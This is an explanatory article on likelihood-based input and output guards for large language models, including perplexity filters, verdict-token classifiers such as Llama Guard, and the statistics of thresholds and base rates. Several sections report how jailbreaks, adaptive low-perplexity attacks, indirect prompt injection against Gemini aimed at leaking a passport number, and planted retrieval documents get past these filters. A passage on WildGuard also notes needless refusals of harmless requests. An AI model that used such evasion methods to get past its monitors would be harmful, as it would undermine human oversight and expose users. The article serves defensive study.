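# Likelihood-based input and output safeguards for large language models

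## What a guard does and which probabilities it can use

A guard is software that scores the prompts users send to a large language model and the responses the model writes, and blocks those that score badly. It plays no part in training this model, which is called the guarded model. When the guard blocks a prompt or response, the user receives a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. In a likelihood-based guard, the score is a probability. Depending on the design, it is the probability of the text itself, of a response given its prompt, or of the verdict "unsafe" according to a trained classifier.

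Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests, but guards are still useful because this training works unevenly. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, with the same intent but increasing bluntness. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, received each version eight times. It answered 12 of the requests at least once when the wording was blunt, and 340 when the wording was indirect. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and for 297 of these, two independent graders both found a harmful answer.

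Nobody in that experiment was attacking the model. People who do attack models use jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call universal jailbreaks especially worrying when the domain is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They add that attackers usually develop new methods against defences that used to work. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the guard, or refines it by querying the guarded system and watching what gets through.

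*SoK*, a survey of guards against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), counts an attack on a guarded system as successful only if the guard lets it pass and the response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet both conditions. How much protection a guard adds to the model's own refusals depends on whether the two fail on different requests. Karne's results are discouraging because each of the seven guards in the main comparison caught the indirect requests that the model refuses anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as those the model answers.

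### Before, during and after generation

An input guard scores the prompt before the guarded model starts, so the model generates nothing for a blocked prompt. However, the guard can use only the prompt to judge whether harm is likely. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) identifies two cases in which harm appears only in the output: when a jailbreak gets past the input check, and when the answer to a harmless request drifts into operational detail.

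A guard that runs during generation can score the unfinished response every few tokens and stop it partway. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built check the prompt first, then score each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the response so far. Other guards that run during generation process the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text. This requires access to the model's internals, as Wang and colleagues note, which outside developers don't have when a company offers the model only through an interface. Any guard that runs during generation has to be early as well as accurate, because it can't take back text the user has already been shown.

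Waiting for the complete response gives the guard the most evidence and the user the longest delay. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, write this arrangement as a product of two models:

$$p(y, v \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(v \mid x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $v$ the verdict, safe or unsafe. The first factor is the guarded model and the second is the guard, and each needs its own pass through a language model. On the phones that Alfarra and colleagues consider, the pair needs about twice as much computation as the guarded model alone, and the user sees none of the response until the guard has processed all of it.

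### Token probabilities, log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and these probabilities add up to 1. To write text, the software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. To score a text that already exists, it draws nothing. It looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that did in fact come next. The probability of the whole text is the product:

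$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle, so programs add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood. It falls with every token, since no probability exceeds 1, and a long text therefore has a lower log-likelihood than a short one however ordinary it is. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

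$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Take the four-token text "The cat sat down", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.303 |
| cat | 0.01 | −4.605 |
| sat | 0.2 | −1.609 |
| down | 0.5 | −0.693 |

The product is 0.0001 and the log-likelihood is −9.21. Dividing the log-likelihood by four and changing the sign gives 2.303, and the exponential of 2.303 gives a perplexity of 10. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

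Replacing "down" with a meaningless string to which the model gives a probability of 0.00005, ten thousand times lower, reduces the log-likelihood to −18.42 and raises the perplexity to 100. In a text of forty tokens, the same substitution would raise the perplexity by only 26%, because perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token. Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it, which need not be the guarded model. Because it measures how improbable a text is, it can be low for a harmful question in plain English.

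### Four scores and the rule that connects them

The simplest score is $p(x)$, the probability of the prompt on its own. Some early guards computed the prompt's perplexity and blocked anything above a threshold. A guard can also send items past its threshold for a closer check instead of blocking them.

A second score, $p(y \mid x)$, is the probability of the response given the prompt. The computation is the same, except that the prompt is in the context and the sum includes only the response's tokens. The score is hard to interpret by itself, since a rambling answer is improbable after any prompt. It becomes informative when compared with $p(y)$, the probability of the same response without the prompt. If the prompt makes the response no more likely, the response has little to do with the prompt.

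The third is $p(v \mid x, y)$, the probability of a verdict given the exchange. A language model trained for moderation processes the exchange, and the guard reports the probability that the model's next word is "unsafe". This word is called the verdict token. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a well-known example of this approach.

The fourth score turns the third around. A class-conditional likelihood is the probability of the text given a label: $p(x \mid v)$ for a prompt, $p(y \mid x, v)$ for a response. The guard computes it once under "safe" and once under "unsafe" and checks which label makes the text more probable. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard on this comparison and used Bayes' rule to connect it with the verdict:

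$$p(v \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x, v)\; p(x \mid v)\; p(v)$$

The last factor, $p(v)$, is the prior, the share of safe or unsafe exchanges before anyone looks at the text. Writing the rule once for "unsafe" and once for "safe" and dividing gives a form that is easier to use:

$$\frac{p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{safe} \mid x, y)} = \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{unsafe})}{p(y \mid x, \text{safe})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{unsafe})}{p(x \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})}$$

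The first two fractions on the right are likelihood ratios, the probability of the same text under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose the response is 50 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", and the prompt is 20 times as probable. Together, these ratios multiply the odds of "unsafe" by 1,000. The probability of harm is then 99.9% if half of all exchanges are harmful, but about 1% if one in 100,000 is.

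The prior therefore matters a great deal, and guards tend to use an unrealistic one. Lek and colleagues assume equal priors when they convert their ratio into a probability, and half of their 40,000 training examples were unsafe. A verdict-token guard has no explicit prior, but it learns an implicit one from training on such a mixture. In either case, a score of 0.999 applies only where harm is about as common as in the training data.

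### The likelihood-ratio test

Any threshold trades off two errors, passing forbidden outputs and blocking permitted ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but neither is useful. The theory of hypothesis testing covers the trade-offs between these extremes.

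Let $f_0$ be the distribution of safe texts and $f_1$ the distribution of unsafe ones. A likelihood-ratio test blocks a text $t$ when

$$\frac{f_1(t)}{f_0(t)} > \eta$$

for some threshold $\eta$. Efendi, Dulek and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, review two ways to choose it. A designer who knows the priors and can put a cost on each kind of error minimises the expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is then the cost of a false alarm times the share of safe texts, divided by the cost of a miss times the share of unsafe texts. With one harmful text in 100,000 and a miss 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, $\eta$ comes to about 100.

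The other way needs no priors. The designer caps the probability of a false alarm at some level $\alpha$ and maximizes the detection probability under that cap. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, the best test is again a likelihood-ratio test, with $\eta$ set so that the false-alarm probability is exactly $\alpha$. (If many texts have a ratio exactly equal to $\eta$, the test may have to block some of them at random.) Blocking a text $t$ adds $f_0(t)$ to the false-alarm probability and $f_1(t)$ to the detection probability, so the designer blocks texts in descending order of $f_1(t)/f_0(t)$ until the false-alarm probability reaches $\alpha$.

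This suits guards, because nobody knows the exact share of harmful prompts in a service's traffic and the share shifts from week to week. In *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) compared standard classifiers with versions that cap one type of error. They used Chinese microblog posts about strikes, a topic on which censors had deleted many posts. The standard classifiers, which minimise total error, missed between 67% and 100% of the posts about real strikes. Versions of the same methods that capped this error at 20% missed between 15% and 20%. The study capped missed posts, whereas a guard's designer would usually cap false alarms, but the mathematics is the same with the labels swapped.

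The lemma also applies to verdict-token guards, at least in the ideal case. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly accurate $p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, y)$ increases with the likelihood ratio of the whole exchange, so both scores rank exchanges the same way, and thresholds on either can produce the same decisions. Real guards differ because they estimate these quantities differently and make different mistakes.

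The lemma's guarantee holds only if the tester knows $f_0$ and $f_1$. Otherwise, as *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) explains, the tester has to estimate both the ratio and the threshold that matches $\alpha$. Lek and colleagues state the lemma for true likelihoods and say that their guard uses estimates instead. If the estimated distributions are wrong, a test that is optimal for them can perform poorly on the real ones. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, found that when neither model fits the data, the real error rates can be lower or higher than the nominal ones, and the false-alarm probability can in some cases climb towards 1 as data accumulate. Their analysis assumes independent observations, which tokens are not, but a similar danger exists for guards, which add up log-ratios over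 hundreds of tokens. A bias of 0.02 per token adds up to 10 over 500 tokens, enough to inflate the ratio about 22,000 times.

The threshold is the easier half to repair. The obvious method is to take a sample of harmless texts and set the threshold so that at most a share $\alpha$ of them exceeds it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets with a target of 5%, and in only about half of them did the true false-alarm rate stay below the target. Their remedy is to rank the scores of $n$ harmless examples that played no part in training and to use the $k$-th lowest as the threshold. The chance that the true rate exceeds $\alpha$ is then at most

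$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{\,n-j}$$

and the designer picks the smallest $k$ that keeps this chance acceptably low. Even the strictest choice, the highest score in the sample, leaves a chance of $(1-\alpha)^n$. Certifying a rate of 0.05% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 6,000 harmless examples, and they have to resemble the traffic that the guard will meet. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) follows the same general plan for monitors that score a conversation as it proceeds, with a threshold from a separate calibration set.

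No such procedure protects the detection rate against an adaptive attacker, because detection depends on $f_1$, which the attacker chooses. The false-alarm rate depends only on $f_0$, which reflects what ordinary users write, and they have no reason to change that.

### Measuring a guard

Evaluations of guards rely on a handful of metrics:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless items that the guard flags. |
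| Detection rate, or recall | The share of harmful items that the guard flags. |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are harmful. |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and detection rate at one fixed threshold. |
| AUPRC | The area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate as the threshold moves through all its values. |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, with predictions grouped by confidence. |
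| Brier score | The mean squared difference between the stated probability of "unsafe" and the outcome, which is 1 for unsafe items and 0 for safe ones. |

AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones. F1 depends on where the threshold is set, so a guard can score high on one measure and low on the other. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard from Google, reached an AUPRC of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.26 on the same set of responses. It ranked the responses well, but the standard threshold of 0.5 was wrong for its scores.

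The last two metrics in the table measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the items that a calibrated guard scores at 0.8, about 80% are unsafe. An operator needs calibration to read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that an item is unsafe, but not to block only the highest-scoring items. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A harmless item scored at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, while one scored at 0.6 adds 0.36.

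### Rare harm and false alarms

Most traffic to a general-purpose model is harmless, so even a guard with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false flags. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and that a guard detects 90% of harmful exchanges with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. That false-positive rate is demanding but realistic. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on a month of real traffic for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. When harm is this rare, nearly all flags are false, so the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate.

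The guard flags 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 500. Of the 509 flags, 9 are correct, a precision of 1.8%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000 harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the level at which Karne compared guards, the guard would raise about 10,000 false flags while catching the same 9 harmful exchanges.

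People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy by taking a detector's low error rates as a sign that its alarms are usually right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict a model's misbehaviour before it happens, corrects for the problem by reporting precision at a stated base rate of 8%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate chosen, and at 8% the guard in the example would have a precision of 99.4%. F1 is just as sensitive to the base rate. The same guard would score 0.95 on a test set that is half harmful, but it scores 0.03 on the million exchanges.

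Whether a precision of 1.8% is acceptable depends on what the operator does with flagged exchanges. If the operator blocks them all, it refuses about 56 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. If it instead sends them to a slower, more accurate second guard, that guard has to check 509 of every million exchanges.

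## Blocking improbable prompts: perplexity filters

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated attack on models trained to refuse harmful requests. With full access to an open-weight model, the attack finds a string that makes the model comply when appended to a request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts the attack's compute budget at 513,000 model evaluations. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the attackers couldn't see. But the strings looked like gibberish, which is improbable under any competent language model. A guard could therefore check for improbable text without considering the prompt's topic.

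Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested the idea on 1,407 prompts that they generated with this attack. They scored the prompts with GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that the researchers counted as real attacks were above 200. Ordinary English prompts usually scored much lower, but some of the about 175,000 harmless prompts they tested had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. They also tested 79 jailbreaks written by people, whose perplexities were no different from those of ordinary text.

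### Whole prompts and windows

A perplexity filter works in three steps:

1. A scoring model processes the prompt once and returns each token's log-probability.
2. The filter converts these into a perplexity, either for the whole prompt or for each short window of consecutive tokens. If it uses windows, it keeps the highest value.
3. It blocks the prompt if that value exceeds the threshold.

Windows are useful because an average can hide a short improbable stretch in a long prompt. Suppose that fluent text has a perplexity of 20 throughout, that an attack string of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000, and that a web address of 10 tokens has a perplexity of 5,000. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is what a filter would do:

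| Prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity in any 10-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 15 fluent tokens and the attack string | 1,750 | 50,000 |
| 180 fluent tokens and the attack string | 44 | 50,000 |
| 190 fluent tokens and the web address | 26 | 5,000 |
| 200 fluent tokens | 20 | 20 |

With a threshold of 1,000, the whole-prompt filter blocks the first prompt but passes the second, although both contain the same gibberish string. The second prompt passes because nine-tenths of it is fluent text, which raises the average log-probability. The windowed filter blocks both. It also blocks the third prompt, which is harmless but contains a web address that has high perplexity within a window. Raising the threshold to 10,000 would separate the address from the attack string in this example, but the perplexities of real addresses and real attack strings overlap.

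Window length also matters, because a few odd words raise the average perplexity of a short window more than that of a long one. Jain and colleagues got their best results with 10-token windows. They cut the prompt into consecutive chunks, which can split a short string between two windows. A rolling window, which moves forward one token at a time, avoids the split but gives a harmless prompt more chances to exceed the threshold.

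### Adding the length of the prompt

Many of the harmless prompts with extreme scores in Alon and Kamfonas's data were very short. A prompt of two or three words gives the scoring model little context to predict from and few other tokens to offset an improbable one in the average. A one-word prompt such as "continue" or "thanks" got no score because it has no second token to predict. The attack prompts were longer because each was a complete request followed by a long string.

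Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and token count. They used LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike a plain threshold, which flags every prompt above a certain perplexity, the classifier can learn that the same high perplexity is suspicious at one length and ordinary at another.

The researchers compared the two methods by F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall than to precision. The best plain threshold was almost exactly 1,000 and scored 87.2% on the test set, against 94.2% for the classifier. Excluding human-written jailbreaks raised the scores to 91.6% and 99.1%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks. Together with the F2 of 99.1%, that recall implies that it wrongly flagged hardly any of the roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts.

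The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Its success on machine-generated jailbreaks covers only a narrow range of attacks, because one program, run with its default settings, produced them for both training and testing. The classifier could learn the typical length of that program's output. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that the scores might shift if the attack ran for longer.

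### Counting pairs of tokens

The scoring model doesn't have to be a neural network. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a filter that predicts each token from only the one before it, using counts of adjacent pairs in a trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of training text. The probability of token $b$ after token $a$ is

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{count}(a, b) + 1}{\text{count}(a) + V}$$

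where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to every count, known as add-one smoothing, gives pairs that never occurred in the collection a small probability instead of zero. Without it, one new pair would make the perplexity infinite.

Suppose $a$ occurs a million times, $b$ follows it 20,000 times, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Then the probability of $b$ after $a$ is about 1 in 52, and the probability of a token that never followed $a$ is about 1 in a million. The filter computes the perplexity of a rolling window of eight tokens and blocks a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276, a threshold chosen so that 99.9% of natural text passes. If every pair of tokens had one of the two probabilities above, a window would exceed the threshold when at least six of its eight pairs had never been seen before.

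Such a filter needs only a lookup table, so it runs without a GPU. An operator can also trace every alarm to particular pairs and their counts, which a neural scoring model doesn't allow. But the filter measures fluency only crudely. A sentence can consist of common pairs and still make no sense, and a rare surname or chemical name can produce several unseen pairs in a row.

### Early results and false alarms

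Jain and colleagues tested whole-prompt and windowed filters on five open-weight chat models of about seven billion parameters, with each model scoring its own prompts. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests in plain English, so those requests alone could not trigger the filter, which was meant to catch only the strings that attackers appended. At most 1% of the attack prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed one. Without a filter, the same attack had succeeded in 79% of attempts on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco, two of the five models.

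The filters also flagged ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a maximum of 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" when used alone and wrote that losing one in ten harmless queries would be untenable.

They then assumed an attacker who knows about the filter and also optimises for low perplexity. Nearly all the resulting prompts could pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack became much less effective against the model. In the most successful variant, 52% of the attacks worked on the model and 32% passed the windowed filter. An attack on the guarded model must both pass the filter and work on the model, so at most 32% could succeed.

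This result was encouraging in 2023. In computer vision, attackers who knew about a detector had usually defeated it, but with this very simple filter they had to choose between fluent strings and effective ones. Jain and colleagues attributed this trade-off to weak programs for finding attack strings, and warned that those programs might improve quickly.

### The test on Gemini

By 2025, automated attacks could produce readable text. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter at Google DeepMind against three automated attacks, one that produces unreadable strings and two that write ordinary sentences. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model retrieves for a user, such as an email. In these tests, the hidden instruction was meant to make Gemini send the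 user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved material because the researchers assumed the user's prompt was innocent.

With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the filter detected 75% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the readable attacks on either model. Shi and colleagues compared window lengths and found that 20 tokens worked best on their data.

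They repeated the test on Gemini 2.0, this time recording how often the attacker's best text succeeded without being flagged. The attackers could query the model but had no access to its weights. Some of them prepared their texts against the unprotected model and others against the model with the filter on:

| Attack | No filter | Filter on, attack prepared without it | Filter on, attack prepared against it |
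|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, first method | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Readable, second method | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Unreadable | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

The 97.8% for unreadable text is compatible with the detection rates on Gemini 1.5, because the figures come from different models and measure different things. A detection rate of 75% is an average over many texts, and an attacker who has generated several can use one that gets through. For the same reason, the lower figures in the last column are not very reassuring. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter gave the attackers' search a poor signal to follow, but attackers can still use a text they prepared without the filter.

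They also expected false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which can be improbable without being suspicious. They doubted that one threshold and window length would suit every topic. They measured the false-positive rate only on emails, so it doesn't show how serious these problems are.

### Why improbable text is a poor proxy for harmful text

The likelihood-ratio test from the previous section makes it possible to state exactly what a perplexity filter looks for. Of the two probabilities in the ratio, the filter computes only the one for safe text, using the scoring model as its estimate. For unsafe text, it in effect assumes an attacker who picks tokens at random, so that every text of $n$ tokens has the same probability, $V^{-n}$. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and dividing by the length gives

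$$\frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{V^{-n}}{p(x)} = \ln(\text{perplexity}) - \ln V$$

Since $V$ is fixed, a threshold on perplexity is a threshold on this average log-ratio. Random tokens approximated the attack strings of 2023 fairly well, but they are a very poor approximation of harmful questions typed by a person or persuasive emails written by a program. Better language models don't fix this, because they improve the estimate of ordinary text but don't change the assumption that attacks look like random tokens.

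A typo can change a prompt's perplexity more than reversing its meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad", and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would therefore block the misspelled sentence.

The same problem affects languages that are rare in the training text. The pair-counting filter wrongly flagged 0.3% of English text, but 29.0% of German and 68.7% of Finnish. It flagged no Chinese text, so the error rate for one language doesn't predict the rate for another. An international service that used a single threshold would therefore wrongly flag some users far more often than others, depending on the language they write in.

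Harmful text can even be more probable than harmless text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examined documents planted to spoil the answers of systems that retrieve material before responding. Language models generated the planted documents, and such text tends to be smooth and predictable. On one question set, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 12.2, compared with 29.0 for the clean ones. Perplexity also varied far more among the clean documents, with a standard deviation of 101.1 compared with 2.1 for the planted ones.

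The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random planted document scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.548, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. On a collection of financial questions, the usual filter, which blocks improbable text, missed every planted document. Reversing it to block probable text would have removed the most reliable clean passages.

Lowering the threshold can't catch attacks whose perplexity is in the middle of the ordinary range, and each reduction blocks more harmless prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried five thresholds on fluent jailbreaks, and the filter flagged none of the 3,000 records.

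### What a cheap filter can still do

Perplexity filters remain in use because they need little compute and still catch the crudest automated attacks. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, describes two rules that developers can switch on. The first uses a larger version of GPT-2 to score the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and blocks the prompt if either part has a perplexity above 1,845.65.

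This rule caught 49 of 50 attack prompts with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. The threshold is the second-lowest score among those same 50 prompts, so it was guaranteed to catch 49 of them. The false-positive rate is more informative, though NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

The second rule targets fluent jailbreaks, which are often long. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the result is high, as it tends to be for long, fluent text. It detected 31% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and flagged 7.4% of the harmless prompts. Many of the false alarms were long sets of instructions like those developers write for their own applications.

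Both rules need one pass through a small model. In NVIDIA's tests, this took 115 to 157 milliseconds on a GPU and two to three seconds on a CPU. Shi and colleagues point out that an operator who runs the guarded model can get the score with almost no extra computation, because that model already computes the probabilities when it processes the prompt.

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for the same library, recommends the rules as a "low-latency and low-cost alternative" to having a language model check every prompt. Replacing that check is risky because low perplexity is no evidence that a prompt is safe. An operator who drops the language-model check relies on the guarded model's own refusals to stop most fluent attacks.

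The same problem rules out using a perplexity filter alone as the first stage of a cascade, in which only flagged prompts reach a second-stage guard that uses more compute. Readable attacks would never reach the second stage. An operator can instead run the filter beside a guard that classifies prompts by meaning, and send any prompt that either one flags to the second stage. Jain and colleagues had already suggested passing improbable prompts to other defences instead of discarding them. At NVIDIA's false-positive rate of 0.04%, the filter would send at most about 400 extra harmless prompts per million to the second stage, and a user who made a typing error would wait slightly longer instead of getting a refusal.

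## Reading a safety verdict from the probability of one word

The most common design, the verdict-token guard, classifies a text by its meaning, unlike a perplexity filter. A language model receives a written safety policy, the prompt and, for an output check, the response, followed by a question about whether the text breaks the policy. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the next word.

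### Llama Guard step by step

Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta built the best-known guard of this kind, which they describe in *Llama Guard* (2023). They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, to classify conversations.

Llama Guard's policy has six hazard categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. It describes in plain language what counts as a violation in each category, and some of these descriptions are debatable. If a user expresses an intent to self-harm, for example, a reply that doesn't link to health resources violates the policy, even if it is entirely supportive. A high score from Llama Guard therefore means that a text probably violates this policy, not necessarily that it is harmful.

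The guard's input has four parts:

1. The numbered categories with their descriptions.
2. An instruction to classify either the user's messages or the guarded model's.
3. The conversation, which can have one turn or several.
4. The output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must list the violated categories.

Changing a few words in the second part turns the input guard into an output guard, so one set of weights does both jobs.

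Inan and colleagues built their training data from the opening messages in a public Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. An internal Llama model wrote responses, some cooperative and some not, and Meta's in-house testers labelled the prompts and responses. Three-quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs were used for training. The categories are uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm. Of the full set, 48% of the prompts and 53% of the responses are unsafe, far more than in ordinary traffic.

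A model trained on one fixed list of categories could learn to ignore the list. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues removed random categories from the input when the example didn't violate them. In other examples they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe", so a request for an illegal weapon counts as safe if weapons aren't on the list. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

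Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts on the quarter of the data held back for testing, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. This test gave Llama Guard an advantage because the examples shared a source and labelling policy with its training data. OpenAI's service scored slightly higher on OpenAI's own test set, 0.856 to 0.847. Llama Guard led by 0.626 to 0.588 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that neither had trained on.

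### From two logits to a probability

A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. Verdict-token guards usually do this for the two verdict words alone. With $z_u$ as the logit of "unsafe" and $z_s$ as the logit of "safe", the score is

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_u - z_s)}}$$

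Suppose the logits are 14.2 for "unsafe" and 12.0 for "safe". The difference is 2.2, and e^2.2 is about 9, so "unsafe" is about nine times as likely as "safe" and the score is 0.90. Logits of 4.2 and 2.0 would give the same score because it depends only on the difference.

Calculating the score from only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" can hide a malfunction. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.0009 and "safe" 0.0001, the score is still 0.90, although 99.9% of the probability is on words that aren't verdicts. Fine-tuning makes this unlikely, but when Inan and colleagues gave the task to the original Llama 2, which hadn't been fine-tuned for it, the model produced only malformed answers.

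Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) has a formula that can correct for this. The guard answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates a policy, and the score is

$$\frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

where $LL$ is the log-likelihood of the answer token. A temperature $T$ above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and the constant $\alpha$ does the same when both answers are improbable. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the malfunctioning model's score falls from 0.90 to 0.52. A model that gives 0.90 to "Yes" and 0.10 to "No" still scores 0.89. In its published tests, however, Google set $\alpha$ to 0, which leaves the ordinary two-word ratio.

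The vocabulary can also contain several tokens for the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which presents IBM's family of guards, adds up the probabilities of all variants of each answer among the 20 most probable tokens. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "Yes", 0.15 to "yes", 0.35 to "No" and 0.02 to "no". The score is 0.46 if only the capitalised words are counted and 0.55 if all four are. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard would pass the text with the first score and block it with the second.

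### What later guards changed

ShieldGemma checks one policy per pass, such as hate speech, and uses the highest score as its overall result. An operator can set a different threshold for each type of harm. But checking six policies takes six passes, and if each policy wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, together they can flag up to 6%.

The arrangement also makes published comparisons easy to misread. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Google reports an F1 of 0.81 for its smallest ShieldGemma model, while Padhi and colleagues report 0.25 for the same model on the same data. Google used the dataset's own definitions, combined the scores for all categories and chose the best threshold. Padhi and colleagues used only the dangerous-content policy and a threshold of 0.5, although the dataset also covers sexual content and hate.

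WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) illustrate the need for the third label with the question of how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a computer program. A correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm score can't reveal over-refusal.

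WildGuard's training set of 86,759 items includes harmless prompts with alarming words. It also includes jailbreak-style rewrites of both harmful and harmless prompts, so the guard can't identify harmful prompts by jailbreak style alone. Filtering with WildGuard reduced the jailbreak success rate in one test from 79.8% to 2.4%.

Google's report lists WildGuard among the guards that return only a yes-or-no answer, but anyone who has the model's weights can read the probability of its label word. The human labels in WildGuard's test set are uncertain. Three people labelled each item, and their agreement on whether responses were harmful had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

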